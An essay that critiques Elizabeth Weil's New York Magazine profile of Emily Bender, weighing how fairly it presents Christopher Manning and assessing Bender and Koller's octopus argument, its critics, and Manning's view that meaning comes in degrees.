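# Elizabeth Weil's account of the disagreement between Emily Bender and Christopher Manning over meaning in language models

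## The article and how it presents Bender and Manning

Elizabeth Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* is a profile of Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a persistent critic of technology companies' claims about chatbots. New York Magazine published it on 1 March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Near the middle, Weil contrasts Bender's view of language with that of Christopher Manning, a professor at Stanford. The two disagree about whether a computer system that learns from text alone can learn what words mean. Their disagreement takes up nine paragraphs of a long article that also covers Bender's student days, the dismissal of two researchers at Google and a movement for robot rights.

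Weil describes herself on her website as a feature writer at the magazine who previously covered California and climate for ProPublica and wrote for the New York Times Magazine for years.

Bender works in computational linguistics, the study of human language using computers. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller published the octopus test, a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate messages without seeing what they are about. A year later she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Manning is best known for natural-language processing (NLP), the building of software that handles human language. In its 2022 conference programme, NAACL, the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, called him the most-cited researcher in NLP. Both earned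 their doctorates at Stanford, Manning in 1994 and Bender in 2000, and both have served as president of the parent association.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings, trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. To produce text, it rates the possible continuations of a string by likelihood, adds one of them and repeats the process. Weil similarly describes the models as looking for patterns in huge quantities of text and guessing the next word. In 2024 lecture slides on the University of Washington's website, Bender defines a language model as "a model of the distribution of the spellings of (parts of) words". Spellings are an example of form, the observable side of language, which includes marks on a page, sounds and bytes. A referent is the thing or idea in the world that a word picks out. The letters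 c-o-c-o-n-u-t are form, and the hard brown object on the beach is the referent. Training only on text gives an LLM many examples of the word but no access to the object. Bender and Manning disagree about what such a system can work out from form alone.

### Manning's entrance

Weil introduces Manning after discussing a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender objected, telling Weil that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do." Weil then writes that some people seem willing to do the same "with the basic tenets of linguistics as well." She immediately introduces Manning as Bender's "current nemesis", a computational linguist who "believes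 language doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself."

Altman's tweet is a joke about human beings, and Bender objects to people who belittle them. Weil then presents Manning as a second example of Altman's habit, although he never calls people parrots in the article. The closest he comes is a remark, partly in Weil's paraphrase, that children's learning is "self-supervised" like an LLM's. Weil also questions his motives, charging that he has adapted his linguistics to fit the technology, but she gives no evidence that the technology came first. The charge is her own, since she does not attribute it to Bender, and so is the word "nemesis".

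Weil next describes Manning's credentials and ties to industry, and only then explains what he thinks about meaning. His NLP class had about 40 students in 2000, 500 in 2022 and 650 in the term when Weil was writing. He directs Stanford's AI laboratory and is a partner in AIX Ventures, a venture-capital firm that funds young AI companies. Weil writes that the boundary between academia and industry is permeable almost everywhere and "practically nonexistent" at Stanford. Manning responds warily ("I should choose my middle ground here carefully") and concedes that strong AI departments end up close to the big companies.

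Weil's facts about Manning are accurate, but her selection of them is slanted. Stanford AI Lab (2025) gives his years as director as 2018 to 2025, when Carlos Guestrin took over, and AIX Ventures' *Meet The Team* lists him as an investment partner. Weil includes "linguistics" in his title, but the details she adds to it are enrolment figures and a fund. Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning*, the home page he maintains, lists a monograph on ergativity (a pattern by which some languages mark subjects and objects) and another on complex predicates. In autumn 2022, a few months before Weil spoke to him, he was teaching Linguistics 200, a course on the foundations of linguistic theory for Stanford's doctoral students in linguistics. A reader who knew about that course would find it harder to picture him as having a loose grip on the basic tenets of linguistics.

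Weil gives a different kind of detail about Bender, including her cats Euclid and Euler, her lunches from the student-union salad bar, and the sheet of paper on her corkboard that reads TROUBLE MAKER. The article mentions the Stanford doctoral robe hanging on the back of her office door well before it describes Stanford as a school where it is "hard to tell where the university ends and the businesses begin."

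Much of this is because the article is a profile of Bender. Weil visited her office and sat in on her students' weekly meeting, but mentions only one conversation with Manning, in late February, just before publication. A profile doesn't have to include personal details about its secondary figure. Weil could also have picked a much weaker opponent. In a Stanford Engineering profile, Manning's Stanford colleague Dan Jurafsky calls him "possibly the single most influential figure" in NLP. Weil chose well, so it is a pity that she left out his standing among researchers.

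### Whose voice states the theory

The pair's "biggest disagreement", Weil writes, "is over how meaning is created". In the three paragraphs on meaning that follow, she does not quote Bender but states Bender's position in the narrator's voice, saying that meaning requires referents, "actual things and ideas in the world, like coconuts and heartbreak". Near the top of the article, Weil has already used the same idea to explain why LLMs are bad at facts. Like the octopus, they "have no access to real-world, embodied referents." Readers therefore meet one side's premise as background, presented in the same way as the explanation of what an LLM is.

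Weil presents Manning's position through quotations. He finds the insistence on referents "narrow" and wants "a broader sense of meaning", which he ties to the contexts in which a word appears. After giving the definition from his paper, Weil adds in parentheses that when she asked him how he defines meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." That is a reasonable answer to one of the hardest questions in philosophy, but its placement makes it read as an admission. Weil does not report asking Bender a similar question.

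In the next paragraph, it is harder to tell Weil's words from Manning's. She writes as a convert to his theory might, saying that stochastic parrots are "not just dumbly coughing up words" and that nobody needs to be stuck in a "fuddy-duddy mind-set". Both phrases are hers and appear outside quotation marks in the article. But the second runs straight into Manning's own words, "meaning is exclusively mapping to the world", so a quick reader will attribute all of it to him. The paragraph ends with Manning's remark, made in conversation, that his case "isn't a very formal argument" and "just hits you". Weil quotes only one sentence from the paper in which he set out his view for other scholars.

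Quoting Manning is also a courtesy to him, though, and a writer who wanted to discredit him would have paraphrased more. Across the nine paragraphs, Weil quotes him at far greater length than Bender, and readers can use the quotation marks to separate his claims from the commentary around them.

### The panel in July 2022

Weil describes a panel from the previous summer at "a big computational-linguistics conference", where the organisers, she writes, put Bender and Manning together "so a live audience could listen to them (politely) fight." They sit at a small table with a black cloth over it, Bender in a purple sweater and Manning in a salmon button-down shirt, and pass a microphone back and forth. Weil describes them "feuding" at length, first over how children learn language and then over what matters in communication.

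The conference was NAACL's 2022 meeting in Seattle, where Bender teaches. The panel, "The Place of Linguistics and Symbolic Structures", was scheduled for an hour from 9.15 on Tuesday 12 July. Symbolic structures are explicit representations such as grammar rules, logical formulas and databases of facts. Neural models had spread through NLP, and the organisers wanted to discuss what role linguistics and symbols "can play (or not)" in deciding what the field should work on. Dan Roth, of the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, moderated. The panellists were Bender, Manning, Dilek Hakkani-Tür of Amazon Alexa AI, and Chitta Baral of Arizona State University, who works on knowledge representation and reasoning. The archive entry for the video, Bender, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues' *The Place of Linguistics and Symbolic Structures* (2022), credits all five.

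Weil mentions two of the panelists. Her explanation of why the organisers assembled the panel is her own interpretation, and probably a joking one, but she does not tell readers that anyone else took part or that the hour had a topic. She does not say whether she attended. She says she met Bender the following winter, so she may well have worked from the video.

People who attended came away with different impressions. Megagon Labs' *NAACL 2022 Highlights* (2022), a summary from a company that sent six researchers, covers every panellist. Baral wanted the field to stop "solving the dataset" and solve the underlying task, perhaps by combining neural and symbolic methods. Hakkani-Tür spoke about the remaining problems of dialogue systems, such as tying their responses to structured stores of knowledge. Bender argued that established scholarship, from the study of child language to sociolinguistics,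 could improve NLP. The summary then introduces Manning's view with the words "In a similar vein". He held that neural models scale better and can capture the world that symbols represent, but that linguistics is the right tool for understanding what NLP systems are for and for analysing and evaluating them. The summary thus puts Bender and Manning on roughly the same side of the panel's stated question, which is hard to reconcile with how Weil introduces Manning.

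The friction was real, however. In *NAACL 2022*, a blog post from months before Weil's article, Aryaman Arora (2022) recalls "a somewhat terse back-and-forth" between Bender and Manning. Arora, who attended as a young computational linguist, thought it raised basic questions about what computational linguists are trying to do by training big language models and whether they could do it some other way. Roth, the moderator, seems to have remembered a debate too. *NS4NLP* (Pacheco, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), tutorial slides that Roth co-wrote that October, lists the panel under the heading "Ongoing Debates in the NLP Community". The same slide carries the words "A regular day on NLP Twitter".

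Arora had no interest in making either Bender or Manning a hero, and the blog post describes a sharp exchange within an hour that also covered other matters. Weil uses that exchange to represent the whole hour. The sweater and the shirt are harmless details, since she describes what both people wore and mocks neither, and the word "politely" keeps the scene from reading as a brawl. The table and the shared microphone matter more, because they make the event seem like a duel between two people.

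### Purpose, money and the law

Weil writes that near the end of the panel, Bender and Manning came to "their deepest disagreement, which is not a linguistic one at all," though she had already called their dispute over meaning the "biggest." This deepest disagreement is about why anyone makes these machines and whom the machines serve. Weil asks both questions in her own voice and takes Bender's answer from the panel, where Bender said that too much effort goes into autonomous machines and too little into "machines that are useful tools for humans."

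Weil does not include any reply Manning may have made on stage. Instead she reports, in the present tense and apparently from the February interview, that he does not favour slowing the technology down and does not think anyone could. He argues that if his side held back, others would do it worse, because there are players "who feel less morally bound." Bender's remark therefore predates ChatGPT, while Manning's comes three months after it. The two also answer different questions, since Bender says what the machines ought to be for and Manning says that somebody will build them anyway. Weil does not report what he thinks they are for.

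Weil discusses financial interests between these two statements. "Manning is invested in the project, literally, through the venture fund", she writes. She adds that Bender has no financial stake, and that without one it is easier to urge careful deliberation before a launch and to ask whom a product might harm. The fund was small by the standards of the industry. *Introducing AIX Ventures*, the launch notice by the firm's co-founder Richard Socher, describes $50 million for startups at the pre-seed and seed stages, when a company is barely under way, and names Manning as one of four investing partners. AIX Ventures later announced a second fund of $202 million. Neither Weil nor Socher says what Manning stood to gain.

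It is fair to disclose Manning's stake when reporting his advice about deployment. A partner in a fund that buys into new AI companies does better when such companies can launch freely. If he then says that slowing AI down is impossible, readers should know about his stake, especially since most of them cannot check the forecast and have to take some of it on trust. But the stake does not prove him wrong, even about deployment. Weil notes that the same argument has drawn people into AI from effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money and careers where they will do the most good.

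Manning's stake in the fund has no bearing on whether the meaning of "coconut" depends on coconuts or on the other words around it. It is also not obvious what the fund would gain from his answer, since a startup's customers want software that works, whatever semantic theory it satisfies. Talk of machines that understand may help to sell machines, but that would only be a reason to read his arguments carefully, as a reader unaware of the stake would have done anyway. His interest in context is also older than the fund. He co-wrote a textbook of statistical NLP in 1999 and later co-developed GloVe, a method that computes a numerical representation of each word from the words that occur near it. If something other than the arguments inclines him to a theory of meaning based on contexts, decades of successful work with contexts seem a likelier influence than shares in some startups, and Bender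 has a career invested in her view as well.

The order of Weil's passage suggests that money explains Manning's theory of meaning, though she never says so. She mentions the fund a few lines after the remark about people who fit linguistics to the technology, and just before she presents his theory. The conclusions she does draw from the fund are about caution and product launches, and those are fair. The contrast between an invested Manning and a disinterested Bender would have been less clear in a fuller account of the panel, because two of the other three people on stage, Roth and Hakkani-Tür, held posts at Amazon.

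Weil includes remarks by Manning about the companies that do not fit the role of industry ally. He does not trust them to police themselves, and he says their talk of responsibility and ethical AI is "just a political position", a way of persuading people that no laws are necessary. He is "in favor of laws", which he considers the only effective way to constrain human behaviour, but he sees "basically no chance of sensible regulation emerging anytime soon" and thinks China is doing more than the United States. These views bring him closer to Bender than "nemesis" suggests. She took her own concerns to Washington later in 2023, and her list of talks, the University of Washington's *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*, includes a congressional roundtable that September and a subcommittee hearing in October.

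The passage ends with nuclear weapons, which Weil points out Manning raised "unprompted". He argued that governments can contain nuclear technology because few people have the knowledge and the infrastructure is large, and that the same has so far been fairly true of gene editing, but not of language technology. Someone who wants to mass-produce disinformation, he said, can buy eight top-end gaming graphics processors for about $1,000 each and a computer to put them in for another $4,000. That machine, for about $12,000 in total, "can let you do something useful", and a few friends with similar equipment can pool it.

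This is a reasonable argument about containment. If he is right about the hardware, a small group can run a text generator that no regulator will ever find. But that doesn't show that governments are powerless over the companies that offer chatbots to millions of people, and the earlier talk of deliberation was about those companies' launches. Weil does not question him about this gap or give Bender a chance to. She introduces his remarks with "None of this is comforting" and quotes them without interruption, including the price of the parts. Then she moves to Toronto on 29 July 2022, where Bender, wearing a flowing teal duster and octopus earrings, is about to give a keynote on dehumanisation.

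## Bender's argument that meaning cannot be learned from form alone

Bender's side of the dispute rests on a paper she wrote with Koller, of Saarland University, when BERT and GPT-2 were the most discussed models. Researchers were writing that such models "understand" sentences, and the press was repeating it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), replied that a model trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" makes this a very strong claim. They meant that we can know without any experiments that no amount of text would be enough.

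Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i that the expression can evoke. Understanding someone means working out i from e. Their next premise is that intents concern something outside language. A person who says "Open the window!" wants something done to a window. The subject of an intent need not be physical, and their examples include bank accounts, computer file systems and worlds that exist only in the speaker's mind. A language model, which for them is any system trained only to predict strings, receives only the expressions, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

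Bender and Koller place a standing, or conventional, meaning between the expression and the speaker's intent. The standing meaning is what the expression contributes in every context. In English, a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings. Listeners go from the words to the standing meaning, then use what they know of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the sitter cannot work out from the name alone that they should slip a hand inside a coat.

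Bender and Koller hold that text alone reveals neither an expression's standing meaning nor what a speaker intends by it on a particular occasion. The first claim is harder to defend, because speakers share standing meanings and leave traces of them in millions of sentences, while one speaker's intent on one occasion may leave hardly any. Most objections to the paper are stronger against the claim about standing meaning.

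### The octopus test and Weil's version of it

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and treats them as more or less interchangeable. Since it has never seen the objects the words refer to, it could not pick a coconut out of a row of things. One day, feeling lonely, O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

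O can handle small talk, which is mostly social and requires only coherent text. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what rope or coconuts are, but it has seen B respond to messages about mangos and nails, so it answers, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. If so, Bender and Koller write, A alone has given the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. A useful answer requires mapping words to things, as well as reasoning and some creativity, so they say O would fail the test at this point.

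Weil opens her article with this story, at first in the paper's own words, and then merges the last two episodes. In her version, A invents nothing, and the catapult becomes the advice O should have given about the bear: "go grab some coconuts and rope and build a catapult". A survives long enough to feel duped, and the octopus is "exposed as a fraud". The merger is neat and keeps the point about the bear, but it loses the catapult episode, in which the deception works. That episode illustrates the idea that a reader's satisfaction proves nothing about the writer, on which Bender has relied heavily ever since.

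Weil also explains the octopus's failure differently from Bender and Koller. "The octopus has no referents," she writes, "no idea what bears or sticks are." Bender and Koller do say that O could not identify the referent of a word, but they trace the failure to O's inability to form and test guesses about what A is trying to get across. "There's a bear on the beach" can be a warning, an invitation to come and look, or an excuse for being late. Bender's account is designed to distinguish these uses, which referents alone cannot do because the bear and the beach are the same each time.

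Replacing intents with referents also changes what the octopus would need in order to learn meaning. If it lacks referents, it needs a camera, but if it lacks access to intents, a camera helps only as far as the pictures show what people are trying to do. The change also makes Bender's position easier for Manning to criticize, since he complains in the article that insisting on referents is narrow.

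### Whether the definition settles the matter

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, read the octopus test much as Weil does. They think it assumes that reference determines meaning, and they object that many meaningful phrases refer to nothing. Nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, and a perpetual motion machine is impossible, yet people understand both phrases. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" is hard to explain by reference. A stamp could be made of glass, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants, and people would still recognise it as a stamp if one paid for it and attached it to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. They think text can reveal these roles because human thinking produced the text, just as the moon's movements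 can reveal gravity because gravity produced them.

The accordion example is a stronger objection to Weil's version of Bender's argument than to Bender's own, which allows for intents about hypothetical worlds. The stamp example is harder to answer. If much of knowing what "stamp" means is knowing how stamps relate to letters and payment, a system that has captured those relations has much of the meaning, even if it could not identify an actual stamp. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they grant that the octopus's concepts lack some parts, such as physical appearance.

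They are less convincing on intent. They argue that an LLM's words express internal states that have conceptual roles, and they think the model probably does some implicit planning. Even if they are right, planning a sentence is very different from wanting something. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which also defends language models against the octopus argument, concedes that the human operator typically supplies the intent.

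Bender and Koller expected disagreement over the word "meaning". They answer that they chose the most general definition they could, and that leaving out the link to something non-linguistic ignores what people use language for. Their answer is reasonable, but *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that under this definition, systems that deal only in form fail to understand "by definition".

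Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. They admit that if these systems ever matched ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it would instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Given their definition of meaning, it is hard to say what a text-trained system could do that they would have to accept as evidence against their conclusion.

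### Children and joint attention

Bender and Koller use studies of children to challenge a common defense of language models, that children also learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. In joint attention, as this is called, each person knows that the other is attending to the same thing. Toddlers whose caregivers named whatever the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies.

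Weil reduces this to one clause from the 2022 panel, that children learn "in relationship with caregivers", and contrasts it with Manning's view that their learning is "self-supervised" like an LLM's. In machine learning, self-supervised training takes the correct answers from the data itself. The program hides the next word, guesses it and checks the guess. Both views can be right, because Manning is describing where the corrections come from and Bender what the child has to learn from. A child might learn by constant prediction while predicting faces, objects and parents' behaviour as well as words.

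The studies make a good case that children don't learn what words mean from form alone, but they are weaker evidence about machines. Bender and Koller conclude from them that nobody should expect form alone to teach machines meaning either. Yet the Mandarin experiment tested whether infants could tell sounds apart, which is a matter of form. If infants need company even for that, and language models master written form without any, then what infants need is a poor guide to what machines need.

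At the panel, Bender extended the point from learning to communication in general, which she described as involving "a pair of interlocutors at least who were working together with joint attention". Manning agreed that people also communicate through facial expressions and head tilts, but called the added information "marginal". The octopus story partly supports him, because A and B understand each other perfectly well with only a telegraph. But they learned English before they were stranded. In slides for her 2023 University of Washington class, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, Bender says that once people have learned the system, they can use it without sharing a situation. Her claim is about how people first learn a language, so Manning's point about facial expressions and head tilts does not answer it.

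### What text gives away

The premise that training data contain only form seems safe, since text is made of characters, but it doesn't settle what a learner can infer from those characters. Statisticians routinely estimate quantities that appear nowhere in their data. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an early discussion of the paper, Julian Michael (2020) makes this point with one of Bender and Koller's own examples.

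Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what the programs do. They argued that the model would be unable to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a function should return. Bender and Koller accepted this but said that the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael doubts that the developer would have to do this. He argues that when a line of code begins by asserting that f(x) equals something, the text that comes next is nearly always the value of f(x), so training a model to predict that text already trains it to work out what the function does, without anyone marking the tests as special.

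Michael then imagines the octopus coming ashore. Suppose O has learned where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms mean. Once A demonstrates the terms, O can use "lavender" correctly, though it has never seen anyone apply the word to a colour. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender came close to agreeing in the online discussion of the paper, where she said that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the structure inside it, could in principle take a learner a long way. The disagreement is then about how much a learner needs from outside language.

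Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the unit-test question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. In their model, each expression has a value in each context. The learner never sees these values and can only query an oracle to find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is what a line like `assert x == 3` shows. The researchers assume that a vast body of text would in effect answer all such queries, because programmers mostly write assertions that pass. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression so that a second program, without access to the oracle, can always use the representations to determine whether two expressions are equal in a context where both are valid.

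Their first theorem favours the octopus. It shows that assertions are enough for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that the oracle identifies as equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the representation, so equal expressions get the same number.

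The second theorem shows that assertions are not always enough once values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small Python-like languages, each with a hidden number M that may be infinite. A function returns whether n is less than M, and n differs from program to program. The learner has to know when the function's result equals True. If it has asked about values of n up to q and the answer was always yes, M could be infinite or it could be q + 1, and the function's result in the next program, where n is q + 1, depends on which it is. However many questions the learner asks, two such possibilities remain.

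This limit is real but narrow. It assumes that the learner must never make a mistake and that n has no upper bound. Merrill and colleagues note that if n is bounded, the learner can find M with a few well-chosen questions. Their proof doesn't cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder. A learner who could run the programs would face the same obstacle, since they would also see only finitely many results and could not rule out a very large M.

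### The library and the photographs

Bender offered a second thought experiment in a 2023 essay. Bjarnason's *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* (2023) linked to the essay on 25 May, and Observational Epidemiology's *Trip to the library* (2025) reproduces much of it. Bender asks the reader, who knows no Thai, to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and good food but no other people. In this scenario, she has removed every book that contains illustrations or writing in any other language. She then asks whether the reader could learn to understand written Thai.

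Bender considers strategies that people have suggested to her. Someone might recognize a book from its layout as a translation of one they know, but that relies on outside knowledge. Someone might also compare the sections of the library to see which words cluster in each. Bender agrees that this would sort the vocabulary, but it would not reveal what any word means. A patient reader could learn what plausible Thai looks like, and perhaps even write some that a Thai speaker could make sense of, but would still not know Thai.

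The library is a better thought experiment than the octopus because it doesn't require predicting which conversations will go wrong. Its weakness is that it relies on what a person could do. A commenter at Observational Epidemiology observes that a person in the library could not answer questions about the books, whereas an LLM often could.

If words relate to one another roughly as things do, a learner who has sorted the vocabulary well might need very little help to match it to the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews recent experiments on this idea. In one study, Aho and colleagues represented words and images as lists of numbers, using methods based on GloVe, which Manning co-developed. They gave a simulated learner a few known links between words and images, then showed it two new words and two new images. The learner chose the pairing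 in which the words' similarities to the known words best fitted the images' similarities to the known images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known links and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Schnaus and colleagues matched words to pictures without giving their system any links between the two. They took one model's similarities among words and another's similarities among pictures, and searched for the pairing that made the two patterns agree best. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million pairings, few enough to check every one, and the best results were 100 per cent correct. A version of the method designed for larger problems sorted CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

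This comes close to a test that Bender and Koller described as ridiculous. They imagined a model with English text and many unlabelled photographs, but nothing to connect the two. They argued that it could not tell how many dogs in a picture were jumping, because the form of English sentences "does not include any information" about which outside things a speaker might mean. The matching results show that it includes some. Sorting photographs into ten kinds is still far easier than counting jumping dogs, and the larger method got nearly half of the photographs wrong. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the shared structure may come from the algorithms, or from all the data having been produced by human beings on one planet. At best, the method recovers what words refer to, and it has no information about what a speaker wanted.

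Bender can fairly reply that photographs are outside information, which is why she took them out of the library. But allowing photographs is a much smaller concession than allowing a teacher, or even a dictionary.

### The bear question since 2020

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem and got suggestions to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never gave eight, and they judged the problem to be beyond "any pure LM". That forecast failed within months. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, and, with some coaxing, reasonable advice about the bear. The University of Washington slides include a question that one of Bender's students asked in spring 2023 about GPT-4's better answers to the bear problem. Current models give useful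 answers without coaxing.

One explanation is that people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, while O had only two islanders' chat. Bender and Koller considered whether O could succeed with enough text, but argued that it would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people keep forming new intents. That holds only if a system without understanding has to memorise its replies. A system that generalises from text can handle a new request without having stored the answer.

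So the bear no longer works as an example of what text cannot teach. The thesis is harder to refute, because Bender and Koller claimed only that a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and a system that passes one test could still fail a more sensitive one. Michael defends the octopus as an illustration of what is missing from a model's input, and quotes Bender making the same point. He says it follows that anyone who sets aside GPT-3's successes should be equally sceptical of GPT-2's failures.

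Current models are poor test subjects for the 2020 argument, because developers train many of them on images as well as text and commonly adjust chatbots using people's judgements of the answers. Bender and Koller explicitly allowed that such additions might teach meaning, to the extent that the data reflect communicative intent. They listed photographs and dialogues marked for success among the promising sources, and a user's verdict on whether an answer helped is similar to marking a dialogue for success. A chatbot's good advice about bears therefore does not refute their thesis, but the thesis no longer shows that the chatbot cannot understand. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture given almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Bender (2023) still said that language models "are trained with just form".

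The same lecture restates the lesson of the catapult as "Coherence is in the eye of the beholder". On this view, a model's output makes sense because the reader makes sense of it. This is a good explanation of why "Cool idea, great job!" satisfies A, and a good reason to distrust fluency. It explains the bear example less well, because a reader can find meaning in a vague compliment, but reading a bad plan generously won't make it keep a bear away.

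Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, used nearly the same phrase against Bender on 25 March 2025, in a debate over whether chatbots understand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder", and that one can judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep it goes. He thought benchmarks do not show it. A is in more or less the same position at the telegraph in Bender's story, which explains why A should be careful about judging understanding this way.

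Bender answered that it is an extraordinary claim to say a system understands, that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that companies must not hide data that would help to verify it. Without that data, she argued, a test may measure only how closely a system models its training text. In 2020 she had offered a proof that needed no such evidence. Asking to see the data is a more modest position, and a stronger one against an opponent whose employer does not publish its training data.

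## Manning's argument that meaning comes in degrees, and what Weil made of it

The "recent paper" that Weil quotes is *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022), an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Most of it is a history of language software for general readers. Manning argues that every kind of knowledge, from grammar to facts about the world, helps a model predict missing words. He grants that there are reasons to doubt whether such systems understand anything, or are "just very elaborate rewriting systems, bereft of meaning", and he answers that doubt in two paragraphs on meaning near the end.

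Manning begins with denotational semantics, which he calls the dominant approach. It treats the meaning of an expression as the set of objects or situations it describes, so "dog" means the set of all dogs. He adds that a mathematical abstraction can stand in for the set. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) explains why linguists want one. Dogs are born and die every day, so the set keeps changing, and if "dog" meant the set itself, its meaning today would have no members in common with its meaning thirty years ago. Linguists therefore treat the meaning as a function that gives the set of dogs in each possible world w, or ⟦dog⟧(w) = {x : x is a dog in w}. The function also covers sentences about dogs in a world without cats.

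Distributional semantics describes a word's meaning by the contexts it appears in. An early version might count what people "capture" in text and find places such as towns and forts about as often as imagination or attention. Neural networks instead give each word a position in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Calculating these positions doesn't involve the things the words refer to, such as actual dogs.

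Manning notes that some people deny that this is semantics at all, and cites Bender and Koller. "I would disagree", he writes. "Meaning is not all or nothing". He also goes beyond the distributional view, suggesting that meaning comes from understanding a network that links a word or phrase to "objects in the world or other linguistic forms". The denser someone's network, the better their sense of the meaning.

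### The shehnai

Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. He writes that someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, but would have a richer idea after hearing it played.

Manning then considers a person who has never seen, felt or heard a shehnai but is told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. In his view, the word now has some meaning for that person, because it connects to India, to reed instruments and to playing music. If the speaker adds that the instrument has holes a bit like a recorder's, multiple reeds and a flared end, the person gains more connections.

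In the last case, the learner has only a short passage from Anuradha Roy's novel *An Atlas of Impossible Longing*. In it, shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house, playing their pipes, and a man who dislikes the wail puts up with it because the groom's family may expect it. Manning says that this reader understands the word "rather less" in some ways, but still knows that a shehnai is a kind of pipe. The reader also has cultural connections, presumably to weddings, that someone who has only held the instrument may lack.

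So someone who has held a shehnai and someone who has read about one each have connections that the other lacks. The reader, for example, doesn't know how a shehnai feels in the hand. Manning's degrees of meaning therefore don't all lie on one scale, and the question of whether a person or a language model understands a word better may have no single answer.

A model trained on text is roughly in the position of the novel's reader, but with vastly more text. Manning concludes that, on his definition, "there can be no doubt" that such models learn meanings. His certainty follows from the definition, much as Bender and Koller's definition guarantees the opposite result. In drawing his conclusion, he also restates the definition in terms of "networks of connections of linguistic forms" and no longer mentions objects. The phrase is loose enough to include them, but a model trained on text has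 only the connections among forms, so his argument works only if those connections are enough for meaning by themselves.

### Weil's sentences and Manning's text

Weil introduces Manning as someone who "believes language doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself." Taken literally, this is wrong, because his definition of meaning includes objects. He also writes that what the models learn about words and the world is "often very incomplete" and needs sensory data to supplement it, and he calls models that take in such data the most exciting direction for the field. He denies only that a learner must have encountered a thing before the word for it can mean anything to them. This claim about learners is compatible with words referring to things, since people who talk about shehnais are talking about instruments whether or not their listeners have seen one.

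Weil's account is more accurate if the reader stresses "need". AIML's *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models* (2025), the abstract of a talk Manning gave at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide, reports his argument that material beyond language is "not necessary to having meaning and understanding", though "very useful in most cases". Weil includes a version of the first claim but omits the second.

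She also writes that Manning "proposed the term distributional semantics". In the essay, he presents it as the approach of modern empirical work in NLP and cites a 2016 article by Gemma Boleda and Aurélie Herbelot for the contrast with denotational semantics. The approach was already familiar by 2019, when Lücking, Cooper and colleagues attacked it as a basis for semantics in *Distribution is not enough*. Weil may have mixed up two terms, since Manning writes "We have proposed the term foundation models" soon after the passage on meaning.

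Weil's choice of quotation is a more serious problem. She quotes Manning as defining a word's meaning as "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears", but that is his summary of what he calls the "simple" view. He defends this view as a kind of semantics and then broadens it. By omitting the broader definition, Weil gives him a theory of meaning that leaves out objects, which seems to confirm how she introduced him.

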